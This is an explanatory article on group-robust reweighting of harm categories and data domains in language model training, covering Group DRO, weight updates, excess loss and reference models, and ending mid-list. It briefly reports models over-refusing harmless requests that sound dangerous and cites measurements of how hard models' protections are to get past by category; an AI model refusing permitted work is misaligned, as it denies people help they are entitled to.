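# Group-robust reweighting of harm categories and data domains in language model training

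## How a good average can hide a badly protected category

Group-robust reweighting is a family of methods for training machine-learning models, including large language models. The developer divides the training data into labelled groups, tracks how well the model does on each, and gives more weight to the groups where it does worst. A group can be a data domain, meaning text from one source or on one subject, such as Wikipedia, computer code or web pages. It can also be a harm category, meaning safety examples about one kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The methods address a problem with ordinary training, which can lower the model's mean error over all the data while the error on a small group stays high or even rises.

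### What training minimises

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a huge body of text and adjust it to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible token. The penalty, called the log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The loss on a group is the mean over all the tokens in it.

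The text comes from many domains in very unequal amounts. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of the field, lists this imbalance among the main defects of training data: technical material and languages with little available text make up a far smaller share than the common kinds of web page. Developers can change the shares through mixture weights, which are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each group counts in training. With weights w and group losses L, training minimises

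average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

If the developer does not reweight the data, each group's weight is its share of the data. This is average-loss training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A model fresh from pretraining will continue a request for help with a crime much as it would continue any other text. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to change this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual order. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, using the same log loss on the response tokens. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training reinforces those that get high scores from a second model trained on human or AI judgments. Some developers skip the scoring model and train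 directly on pairs of a better and a worse response.

To check the result, testers send the model harmful requests, and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. The judge is sometimes a person but more often another language model. A category's harmful-response rate is the share of its test prompts that get a response judged harmful.

### Two categories, one number

Take an invented model and two invented harm categories. Category A holds 90% of the safety prompts, and the model responds harmfully to 2% of them. Category B holds the other 10%, with a harmful-response rate of 30%. The overall rate is

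0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 1.8% + 3% = 4.8%

A developer who sees only the 4.8% average can infer almost nothing about B. The average would be the same if B's rate were zero and A's were 5.3%, or if B's were 48% and A's were zero. The average can also hide a decline in B's protection between versions. If the next version of the model lowers A's rate to 0.5% while B's rises to 40%, the average drops to 4.45% and the model looks safer, even though requests in B now succeed a third more often.

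The proportions matter for training too. Lowering A's rate by one point takes 0.9 points off the average, and getting the same 0.9 points out of B takes a cut of nine. Average-loss training does not ignore B, which after all produces 3 of the 4.8 points. But it counts an improvement in B at a ninth of the same improvement in A, however bad B has become. (Group-robust methods instead aim at the loss on whichever group is currently worst, so a group's size no longer sets its importance.)

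The 4.8% average is a fair forecast of harm only if real requests arrive in the same nine-to-one proportion and every harmful response does equal damage. The people who built the test set chose its mix, and users may send a different one. If half the requests concern B, the same model has a harmful-response rate of 16%. If nine in ten do, the rate is 27.2%. A person who wants exactly the help that B covers will ask about B every time, so for that person the rate is 30%.

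### Uneven protection in current models

Some real models have wider gaps than the invented one. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports results for three versions of Mistral-Large on 300 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each version complied with and uses the paper's labels for the versions.

| Category | Requests | Helpful | VA | SA |
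|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 65 | 72.3 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 43.3 | 13.4 | 35.8 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 26.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Miscellaneous harm | 22 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 12.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| All requests | 300 | 35.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 |

The Helpful version complies with 35% of requests overall, but with only 4% of harassment requests and 72.3% of misinformation requests. The averages in the other two columns differ by 6.7 points even though their misinformation rates are identical, and the gap comes from cybercrime and illegal activities. Some cells cover few requests, and the 4% harassment rate is one response out of 25.

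Companies' own figures also vary by category. In August 2026 OpenAI published scores for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, where a score is the share of responses that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. The model scored 0.997 on nonviolent illicit behaviour, 0.934 on self-harm and 0.765 on gore. OpenAI builds these tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The gore prompts may be harder than the others, so changes within one category are easier to interpret than differences between categories. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the scores on violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour rose while the score on gore fell from 0.812 to 0.604. The gore score took two updates to recover, reaching 0.827. Improvement in some categories does not have to come with decline in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra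 System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model performed on par with GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all the safety evaluations.

In *HarmProfile* (2026), every model tested produced harmful content in all 15 categories, but the categories with the most risk differed between models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested assistants that handle sound and images as well as text, found a case similar to the invented example in Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The model had a substantially lower overall rate of unsafe responses but was still disproportionately vulnerable on psychological harm.

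Some patterns still hold across models, and harassment is the best example. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that harassment was the best-protected HarmBench category in all seven open models it covered, while misinformation and cybercrime were on average the worst protected. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 older models on 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Average compliance was lowest for harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, at between 9% and 11%, and was 50% or more in eight categories. Compliance was very high for legal advice, which many developers are happy for a model to give, so part of the spread reflects disagreement about what belongs on a list of harms.

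Dedicated safety training does not remove the unevenness. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation it takes to get past a model's protection in each harm category. One of the models tested was Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model from Alibaba that had received extra safety training through reinforcement learning. Getting past its protection took roughly five times as much computation for harassment and bullying, its best-protected category, as for cybercrime, its worst. The rates of harmful responses do not necessarily differ by the same factor. In this test, the safety training raised the computation needed overall, but on a second measure the model was less well protected on cybercrime and illegal activities than the same model without that training.

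The Mistral, Qwen and seven-model results all use HarmBench, so they may partly reflect the particular requests its makers wrote for each category. Xie and colleagues wrote or reworked most of the requests they used, and they also found that harassment was well protected.

### How skewed the safety data are

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the fivefold spread to uneven coverage in safety fine-tuning datasets. They write that some types of harm get more than three times the coverage of others, and that models end up weaker on the types with less coverage. They cite the 2025 conference version of *SORRY-Bench* for this.

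Xie and colleagues, however, counted test prompts, not fine-tuning data. They took 3,656 prompts from ten earlier test sets and had the language model GPT-4 sort them into their 44 categories. Prompts about self-harm were about a third as common as prompts about fraud. Hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes also took up a disproportionate share, while crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy got very little. A failure on fraud would therefore move an average over those ten sets about three times as much as an equal failure on self-harm. The count is good evidence of which harms testers have focused on, but not of what any developer trained on, so the link from skewed training data to the spread in the Qwen model remains a reasonable guess.

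There is less direct evidence on training data, but it suggests the same thing. *DT-Guard* (2026) documents the training set of a safety classifier, a separate model that flags unsafe text. The classifier's builders sampled from about 1.12 million examples by category, across nine types of risk, to keep the largest categories from dominating. They still describe some categories in the balanced set of 811,897 examples as sparse, such as politically sensitive content.

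The tests in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) leave out HarmBench's copyright requests because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The paper explains that the training examples probably contained little good material on copyright. It is open about this practical decision, but leaving the category out also raises the average score without making any model safer.

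### Why more examples or equal counts may not be enough

Collecting more safety examples, or taking the same number from each category, would solve the problem if size were its only cause. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Some runs drew the safety examples at random, and others drew equally from every harm category. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 with no safety examples. With 150 examples, it scored 1.48 with random sampling and 1.32 with equal sampling. With 500 examples, it scored 0.64 with either method, and with 1,000 it scored 0.57 with random sampling and 0.53 with equal sampling.

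Equal counts therefore helped a little when data were scarce and hardly at all when there were more. The content of the examples mattered about as much. When the researchers kept the equal counts but used only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, the score at 150 examples fell further, to 1.19. All these scores are averages over 700 test prompts from 14 categories, so they don't show whether the weakest category improved.

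Adding more data improved the average far more than balancing the data did. But as the number of safety examples grew, the model also refused more harmless requests that only sound dangerous. A standard test prompt of this kind asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Categories also differ in difficulty, regardless of size. A request for an abusive message to a colleague has an obvious purpose, but a question about regaining access to an online account may come from the owner or from a thief, and both can word it identically. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* calls such requests dual-use. It reports that most of the dual-use requests in its tests fell in one category, illicit behaviour, and that most high-risk questions about biology are also dual-use. Adding refusals to the training data for such a category teaches the model to turn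 away students and researchers, while adding helpful answers risks giving away dangerous detail.

OpenAI responded by changing training to reward the model for helping as far as it safely can, instead of pushing it to choose between refusing and complying. In a controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use requests about illicit behaviour but fell slightly on openly malicious requests in the same category. The researchers judged the extra failures likely to be of low severity.

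In the invented example, B might be at 30% because it has few training examples, because its requests are hard to judge, or both. A developer who gives B as many examples as A addresses only the first cause, and has to measure B separately to find out how much of the problem remains.

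## The worst-group objective and the online weight update

Researchers call training for the worst group's loss group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Most later work builds on the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested on image and text classifiers. Let θ stand for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), L_g(θ) for the model's mean loss on group g, and q_g for that group's mixture weight. Group DRO solves

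min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

For a given model, the inner maximum is the highest weighted loss that any mixture weights can produce. The outer minimization finds the model for which this loss is lowest.

Take a model with invented losses of 0.2 on harassment, 0.5 on fraud and 1.0 on self-harm. With equal weights, the weighted loss is about 0.57. Moving a tenth of the total weight from harassment to self-harm adds 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.08, and moving weight from fraud to self-harm raises the total too. The total stops rising only when self-harm has all the weight, at 1.0. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, so the inner maximum is simply the worst-group loss. (If two categories tie for worst, any split of the weight between them gives the same total.)

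The weights are still useful in the formula because they represent the different mixes of requests a model may receive. The worst-group loss is an upper bound on the average loss for any such mix. The bound holds only for mixes of the groups that the developer has labelled, and only if new requests within each group resemble the old ones.

*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses the model to lower the weighted loss, and the other chooses the weights to raise it. The solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a training run, a few lines of arithmetic set the weights.

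### Why the losses need not end up equal

At a saddle point of the Group DRO objective, all groups with positive weight have the same loss, which is the maximum across groups. If one of them had a lower loss, shifting its weight to the worst group would increase the weighted total, so the weights would not be optimal. Groups with zero weight can have lower losses, so Group DRO does not necessarily make every group's loss equal.

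For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is θ² on fraud, (1 − θ)² on self-harm and always 0.1 on harassment. The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = ½, where fraud and self-harm both have a loss of 0.25. Fraud and self-harm then each get half the weight, and harassment gets none.

Now add 2 to the self-harm loss at every value of θ, as if those examples were inherently hard to predict. Self-harm is now the worst category whatever the model does, so it takes all the weight and the solution moves to θ = 1. The losses there are 2.0 on self-harm, 1.0 on fraud and 0.1 on harassment, and no two are equal. The move from ½ to 1 lowered the self-harm loss from 2.25 to 2.0 and quadrupled the fraud loss. (Excess loss, which subtracts what a reference model achieves on the same text, is meant to prevent this.)

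Forcing the losses to be equal would hurt the easier groups without helping any other group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that one way to get the best equal-error model is to solve the worst-group problem and then deliberately raise the error on every group that is doing better.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) observes that, with more than two groups, many models can share the same lowest worst-group loss and still differ widely in their losses on the other groups. In the example where fraud and self-harm tie at 0.25, the harassment loss could rise from 0.1 to 0.25 without changing the group DRO objective. To address this, the paper proposes minimising the highest loss, then choosing among the tied models the one with the lowest second-highest loss, and so on.

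### The update, step by step

The obvious way to train for the worst group is to find it at each step and train only on that. An earlier algorithm, by Oren and colleagues, did pick out the worst group at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually. It starts from a set of weights, normally equal ones, and repeats five operations:

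1. Pick a group at random, with every group equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Measure the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size that the developer chooses.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the model to reduce the loss on the example, scaling the size of the update by the group's new weight.

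The loss L_g appears in the exponent because it is the slope of the objective Σ q_g L_g with respect to q_g. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive, so a group with a small weight can always regain weight. This method is called exponentiated gradient ascent. In practice, training uses batches of examples, and Sagawa and colleagues measured less than 5% extra running time compared with ordinary training. *TPO* (2026), a method for training on pairs of better and worse responses, applies the same multiplication and then pulls the weights back if they have moved too far from a base mixture.

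Suppose a batch contains examples from all three harm categories, so all three weights change. The weights start at one third each and η is 1. Since the starting weights are equal, they cancel, and the new weights are proportional to exp(0.2) = 1.22, exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1.0) = 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 5.59, gives about 0.22 for harassment, 0.30 for fraud and 0.49 for self-harm.

The model then trains with those weights. Suppose its self-harm loss falls to 0.4 while the other two losses stay the same, so fraud is now the worst category. The second update multiplies the current weights by exp(0.2), exp(0.5) and exp(0.4), then divides the results by their sum.

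| Category | Loss, step 1 | Weight after step 1 | Loss, step 2 | Weight after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Fraud | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Self-harm | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

Fraud gains weight, but self-harm still has the most, and its weight rises slightly from 0.486 to 0.491. Because the updates multiply, each weight depends on the sum of all the losses so far, which is now 1.4 for self-harm and 1.0 for fraud. If the losses stayed at their second-step values, the gap between these sums would shrink by 0.1 per step, so fraud would need four more steps to equal self-harm.

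### When the worst group keeps changing

This lag matters if the worst group changes often, as it does in current training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, found that the worst data source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 in training on preference pairs and 20 in reinforcement learning, with wide variation between experiments. In one reinforcement learning run on two kinds of puzzle, the easier puzzle became the harder one partway through. Exponential weights based on accumulated history still gave more weight to the previous worst source until enough new observations outweighed the old ones.

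The alternative rule discounts old losses and prioritizes sources the model has not trained on recently. It had the highest worst-source accuracy in five of six main settings. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 77.9% on its worst source with uniform sampling, 82.6% with a version of exponential weights and 84.9% with the new rule. The sources were subjects and task types, not harm categories, and several of the comparison methods were simplified versions.

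Reacting faster makes the weights more sensitive to short-term noise. Zang and colleagues had to add smoothing to keep their rule stable. Noise also affects pretraining, where *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy losses on individual domains can make the learned weights swing substantially. DoReMi, a method for weighting pretraining data, handles these swings by using the average of its weights over the whole run.

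### What the step size does

Each update multiplies the ratio between two groups' weights by exp(η × the difference between their losses). With the losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and equal starting weights, η = 0.1 gives new weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, which are still nearly equal. With η = 10, self-harm gets 99.3% of the weight after a single step, so the method trains almost entirely on the worst group. Even with a small step size, the weights can move far from equal over many steps. Ten steps with η = 0.1 have the same effect as one step with η = 1 if the losses stay constant, but they average over ten measurements of the losses instead of relying on one.

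In some versions of the method, the weights come only from current or recent losses and do not accumulate over the whole run. The step size then also determines what objective the model is trained on. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, show that weights proportional to exp(η L_g) correspond to minimising a soft version of the worst-group loss,

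(1/η) × log Σ exp(η L_g)

The soft version is never below the true worst-group loss and exceeds it by at most log(number of groups)/η. In the three-category example, the worst loss is 1.0, and the soft version is 1.72 with η = 1 and 1.0007 with η = 10. Raising η therefore brings the soft version closer to the worst-group loss and leaves less weight on the other groups.

Panaganti and colleagues used mathematics problems to test how much stable weights matter. With standard reinforcement learning, the model solved 33.9% of the problems in its worst group on the first attempt. Group DRO with fixed problem classes as groups raised this to 37.7%, but its weights concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that smooths the losses over time kept about 24 groups active and reached 39.6%. Their full method also reserves a small equal share of the weight for every group, which stops any group's weight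 from falling close to zero.

### How fast it converges, and under what assumption

Sagawa and colleagues prove a limit on how far their algorithm can be from the best possible worst-group loss after T steps. With m groups, the expected gap is at most

2m × √( 10 × (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

The three B terms are upper limits on the size of the parameters, on how steeply the loss can change, and on the loss itself. The √T in the denominator matters most, because it means that halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over the whole run, not to the final model.

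The bound also grows in proportion to the number of groups, m. Soma and colleagues reduced this to roughly the square root of m by drawing groups in proportion to their weights instead of uniformly. With 44 harm categories, as in *SORRY-Bench*, that factor would fall from 44 to about 6.6. Soma and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on their best rate by more than a constant factor.

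All these guarantees assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Training that keeps going downhill on a convex loss ends up at the lowest value, but the loss of a neural network has many separate valleys. The proof therefore does not cover language models, and the case for using the algorithm on them is empirical. Sagawa and colleagues report that it behaved well on the networks they trained.

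Even in the convex case, the standard guarantee limits only each group's loss averaged over the run, so the averages can be low while some group is doing badly at every step. For example, if two categories alternate between losses of 1.0 and 0, with one high whenever the other is low, each averages 0.5 but the worst loss is always 1.0. Zang and colleagues use a stricter measure that adds up the worst loss at each step. Their bound on the average gap also requires convexity, and it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of steps T, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

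### Fixed weights as a simpler alternative

A developer could fix the weights in advance instead of updating them online, usually by inverse frequency. Each group's weight is then one divided by its share of the data, so every group counts equally in total. This corrects only for group size. If harassment, fraud and self-harm had equally many examples, their weights would stay equal whatever their losses were.

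Sagawa and colleagues compared the two approaches with average-loss training on three classification tasks. In Waterbirds, the model classifies the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird, and most training photographs have the matching background. In CelebA, it classifies the hair colour of celebrities, and the data include very few blond men. In MultiNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, and a model can learn to rely on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

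| Task | Average-loss training | Fixed upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, fixed weights got most of the benefit, but on MultiNLI they did slightly worse than no weights. The smallest MultiNLI group, pairs whose second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Equal group weights make each of these count about 44 times as much as an example with the same label but no negation word. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a group's weight once the model has learned that group. Its average accuracy on MultiNLI was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for average-loss training.

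These 2019 results came from small models and depended on limiting how closely the network fitted its training data, since small groups are easy to memorise. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the comparison on four tasks, giving every method the same number of tuning attempts. On three of them, the differences between Group DRO and simple group balancing were not statistically significant. The exception was again MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 78.0% and fixed group weights reached 69.6%. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size did about as well as fixed weights, and training was seven times faster than with Group DRO, so Idrissi and colleagues advise trying that first.

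For safety data, balancing seems the sensible baseline for Group DRO to beat. Balancing should do well if the weak categories are weak because they are small, though Pham and colleagues' results with equal counts give some reason to doubt that size is the cause. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models. Without group labels in the validation data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points, so a developer who avoids the online update still has to measure every category.

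### When no fixed weights work

Inverse frequency is only one choice of fixed weights, and a better choice might match Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is convex, there is always some fixed set of weights for which the robust model also minimises the weighted loss. However, finding those weights means solving the original problem, so using them saves no work.

If the loss is not convex, the right weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that has only two data points and one parameter. A simplified version needs just three possible models:

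| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model C is the robust choice. If point 1 has weight w and point 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. Minimizing any fixed weighted loss therefore produces a model that fails completely on one of the points.

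*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids the problem by minimizing over all functions from inputs to predictions, rather than over a network's parameters. Averaging the predictions of two such functions always gives another valid function, whereas averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a useless network. The usual losses are convex in the predictions, so the averaged predictor's loss on any example is at most the average of the two original losses. In the table, averaging the predictions of A and B would give a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, which is better than C. The counterexample works only because its three models don't include that predictor.

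Over all bounded functions, a best fixed mixture does exist. It is the mixture on which the best possible predictor has the highest loss. A model that fits this mixture perfectly also has the lowest possible worst-group loss. For the log loss, any local maximum found when searching for this mixture is also a global maximum. MixMax first trains a separate model on each group, then adjusts the weights with the same exponential rule to maximize the combined predictor's loss. The developer can train a new model on the resulting mixture or use the weights to combine the group models' predictions.

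The theorem requires a bounded loss, a model flexible enough to represent the best predictor, and training that finds it. The log loss has no upper limit unless predicted probabilities stay above some minimum, which a developer can enforce. The other two conditions are harder to meet when a developer fine-tunes a small model on a few hundred safety examples. In Thudi and Maddison's experiments, which used small transformers on synthetic sequences and decision-tree models on tabular data, MixMax matched or beat the alternatives. The tree models had relative accuracy gains of 2.3% to 5.9% on data where the groups differed moderately. It is still an open question whether a large language model is close enough to the ideal case for one fixed mixture to suffice.

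### Reweighting and resampling

A developer can apply a weight of 0.49 on self-harm by reweighting or resampling. In reweighting, the developer multiplies the loss on each self-harm example and leaves the data stream unchanged. In resampling, the developer draws self-harm examples more often. The algorithm in Sagawa et al. combines the two, since it draws the groups equally often and then scales each update by the group's weight. Soma et al. and Zang et al. use resampling.

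For a given model, resampling and reweighting produce the same update on average, but the noise differs. Suppose 10 of the 100 examples in a batch concern self-harm, and the developer wants them to count as 30. Resampling brings in 20 more examples. Reweighting multiplies the loss on the existing 10 by three, so the variance of their contribution is three times what 30 separate examples would give. However, resampling uses up a small category faster, which leads to repeated examples. Reweighting is also easier to run. *DomainPilot* (2026) notes that reweighting adds almost no data-loading overhead, because it changes only how the loss is computed.

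Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Data Schedule* (October 2026) that changing the data mixture and weighting the loss also lead to different models. Changing the mixture alters both how much of a domain the model sees and how strongly that domain drives learning. A loss weight changes only the strength, much like giving each domain its own learning rate. For a simple linear model with two domains that do not interfere with each other, they prove that if each domain has its best learning rate under any given mixture, no other mixture with a single shared learning rate can do as well on both. Any other mixture gives one of the domains fewer examples per batch, and the extra noise makes the model worse on that domain.

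Their experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Only the order of the data and the loss weights changed between runs. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
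| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed throughout, equal loss weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, mathematics loss counted twice | 32.27 | 38.59 |

Doubling the loss weight on mathematics improved both scores, even though the model saw the same amount of each domain. Changing the loss weights also worked better than some changes to the mixture. The 7:1 and 3:1 mixtures with equal loss weights each did worse on both tests than the same mixture with a doubled mathematics loss. No reweighted run beat a mixture with equal amounts of knowledge and mathematics on both tests, so the experiments do not show that reweighting can replace resampling. Most of the results come from a single run.

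Li and colleagues' automatic rule does the opposite of Group DRO by giving more weight to domains with lower losses. Each domain's weight is proportional to one divided by the square root of its loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and equal amounts of data, the normalized weights are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, almost exactly the reverse of the first step in the worked example. The rule raised all five benchmark scores in their largest run, by an average of 7.8 points, but they warn against taking the gains as evidence of better safety. They justify the rule by arguing that domains with high losses produce noisier updates, and that a smaller weight reduces this noise. Group DRO relies on extra weight to lower a high loss, but some of that loss may be impossible to remove.

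## Excess loss and the choice of reference model

No model can predict random text well. If a computer generates an access key at random, even a perfect model can only spread its probability evenly over the possible characters. The lowest possible mean log loss on a text is its entropy, and more training cannot reduce the loss below that. For the roll of a fair die, the entropy is log 6, or about 1.79.

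Ordinary writing also has a minimum loss above zero, because most sentences could have continued in several ways. In safety data, a good reply to someone who mentions self-harm can take many forms, while refusals to help with fraud often repeat a few stock phrases. A model that has learned both equally well would therefore have a higher loss on the self-harm replies.

Loss differs greatly between data domains. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model has a loss of 0.71 on computer code from GitHub and 2.03 on books. The 13-billion-parameter version has losses of 0.67 and 1.95. Nearly doubling the model's size reduced the loss on books by only 0.08 and left a gap of about 1.3 between the two domains. Group DRO on the raw losses would keep shifting weight from code to books, however little the model gained from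 it.

*Adaptive Data Optimization* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2024) compares its method, which subtracts an estimate of each domain's minimum loss, with an earlier one that favours domains with high raw loss. On GitHub, a small model reached a loss of 1.40 with the new method and 1.54 with the earlier one. Wrong labels cause the same problem as random text. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) points out that a task with many labelling errors has a high loss but gives the model nothing useful to learn.

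*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates a drawback of minimizing the worst-group loss with a small example. Values in one group are always 0.1, and values in the other are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both groups, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.04 on the constant group and 0.29 on the random one, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The loss on the random group would be at least 0.25 for any prediction. The worst-group rule picks 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random group by 0.03 and raises it on the constant group by 0.21.

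### Subtracting what no model could predict

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, proposed measuring each group's loss from its own minimum. Their groups are topics. For a text x from topic z, the baselined loss is

log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x)

where p(x | z) is the true probability of the text within the topic and p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over all the text in the topic, the second term is the ordinary log loss L_z. The first term averages to −H_z, where H_z is the topic's entropy. The mean baselined loss is therefore

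L_z − H_z = Σ p(x | z) log [ p(x | z) / p_θ(x) ]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the topic's true distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The baselined loss thus measures how much lower the loss of a perfect model of the topic would be.

Average-loss training does not need this correction. With fixed weights, the entropies add up to a constant, so subtracting them does not change which model is best. In Group DRO, subtracting the entropies changes training, but only by changing the weights. The entropies do not depend on the model's parameters, so for any given weights the model's update is the same with or without them.

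Oren and colleagues use the baselined loss in an objective they call topic CVaR. The name comes from conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of the total. Training on this objective minimises the highest weighted KL divergence that any permitted mix of topics can produce. A mix is permitted if no topic's weight exceeds its share of the training data divided by α, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

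Suppose the data are 10% self-harm, 20% fraud and 70% harassment, and α is 0.2. A category's weight can be at most five times its share of the data, so self-harm can have at most 50%. If self-harm has the highest baselined loss and fraud the second highest, the worst permitted mix is half self-harm and half fraud. If α is 0.1 or lower, the limit on self-harm disappears and the objective becomes Group DRO on baselined losses. The training algorithm assigns weights in this way at every step, starting with the category whose average loss so far is highest.

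To test the method, the researchers trained small language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, mixed with varying amounts of news. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean log loss, on reviews alone. Average-loss training gave a perplexity of 32 with no news and 43 when news made up 90% of the mixture. Topic CVaR lowered the second figure by 5.5 points, about half of the increase. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which the training data did not include.

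The improvement depended on subtracting a baseline from the loss. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy than reviews, and did poorly on reviews. Protecting arbitrary sets of sentences instead of topics was far worse, raising perplexity above 80, because the worst sentences were often garbled. The models were small and the text came from only two main sources, but the reason for subtracting a baseline applies to log loss at any scale.

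### Where the reference loss comes from

Nobody knows the true probability of a text, so a reference model has to stand in for it. Oren and colleagues fitted a bigram model to each topic, which predicts every word from the one before it. Its loss is well above the entropy, but they note that this does no harm if the gap is about the same on every topic. Subtracting the same constant from every group's loss doesn't change the order of the groups, and the constant cancels out of exponential weights.

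A bigram model is unlikely to meet that condition on a mixture of code and prose. In code, a bracket may close hundreds of words after it opens, and a model that sees only one previous word cannot learn the connection. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that how random a text appears depends on the observer's computing power. Their extreme case is a strong pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output no observer with realistic resources can tell from noise without the secret starting value. To a lesser degree, a weak reference model also fails to capture learnable structure, so that structure counts as noise and a domain rich in it looks closer to its minimum loss than it is.

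In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) replaced the bigram model with a neural network of the same size and design as the model it guides, so that the two have losses on a similar scale. They trained this reference model once, on either the default mixture of domains or equal shares of each, so its quality on each domain depends partly on how much of that domain the mixture contained.

A third option is to train a separate specialist for each task. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training on response pairs. The DPO loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one, compared with the model's starting point. (DPO papers call that starting model a reference model as well, but it has a different job.) The method has five steps:

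1. Train one specialist on each dataset, for three passes through the data.
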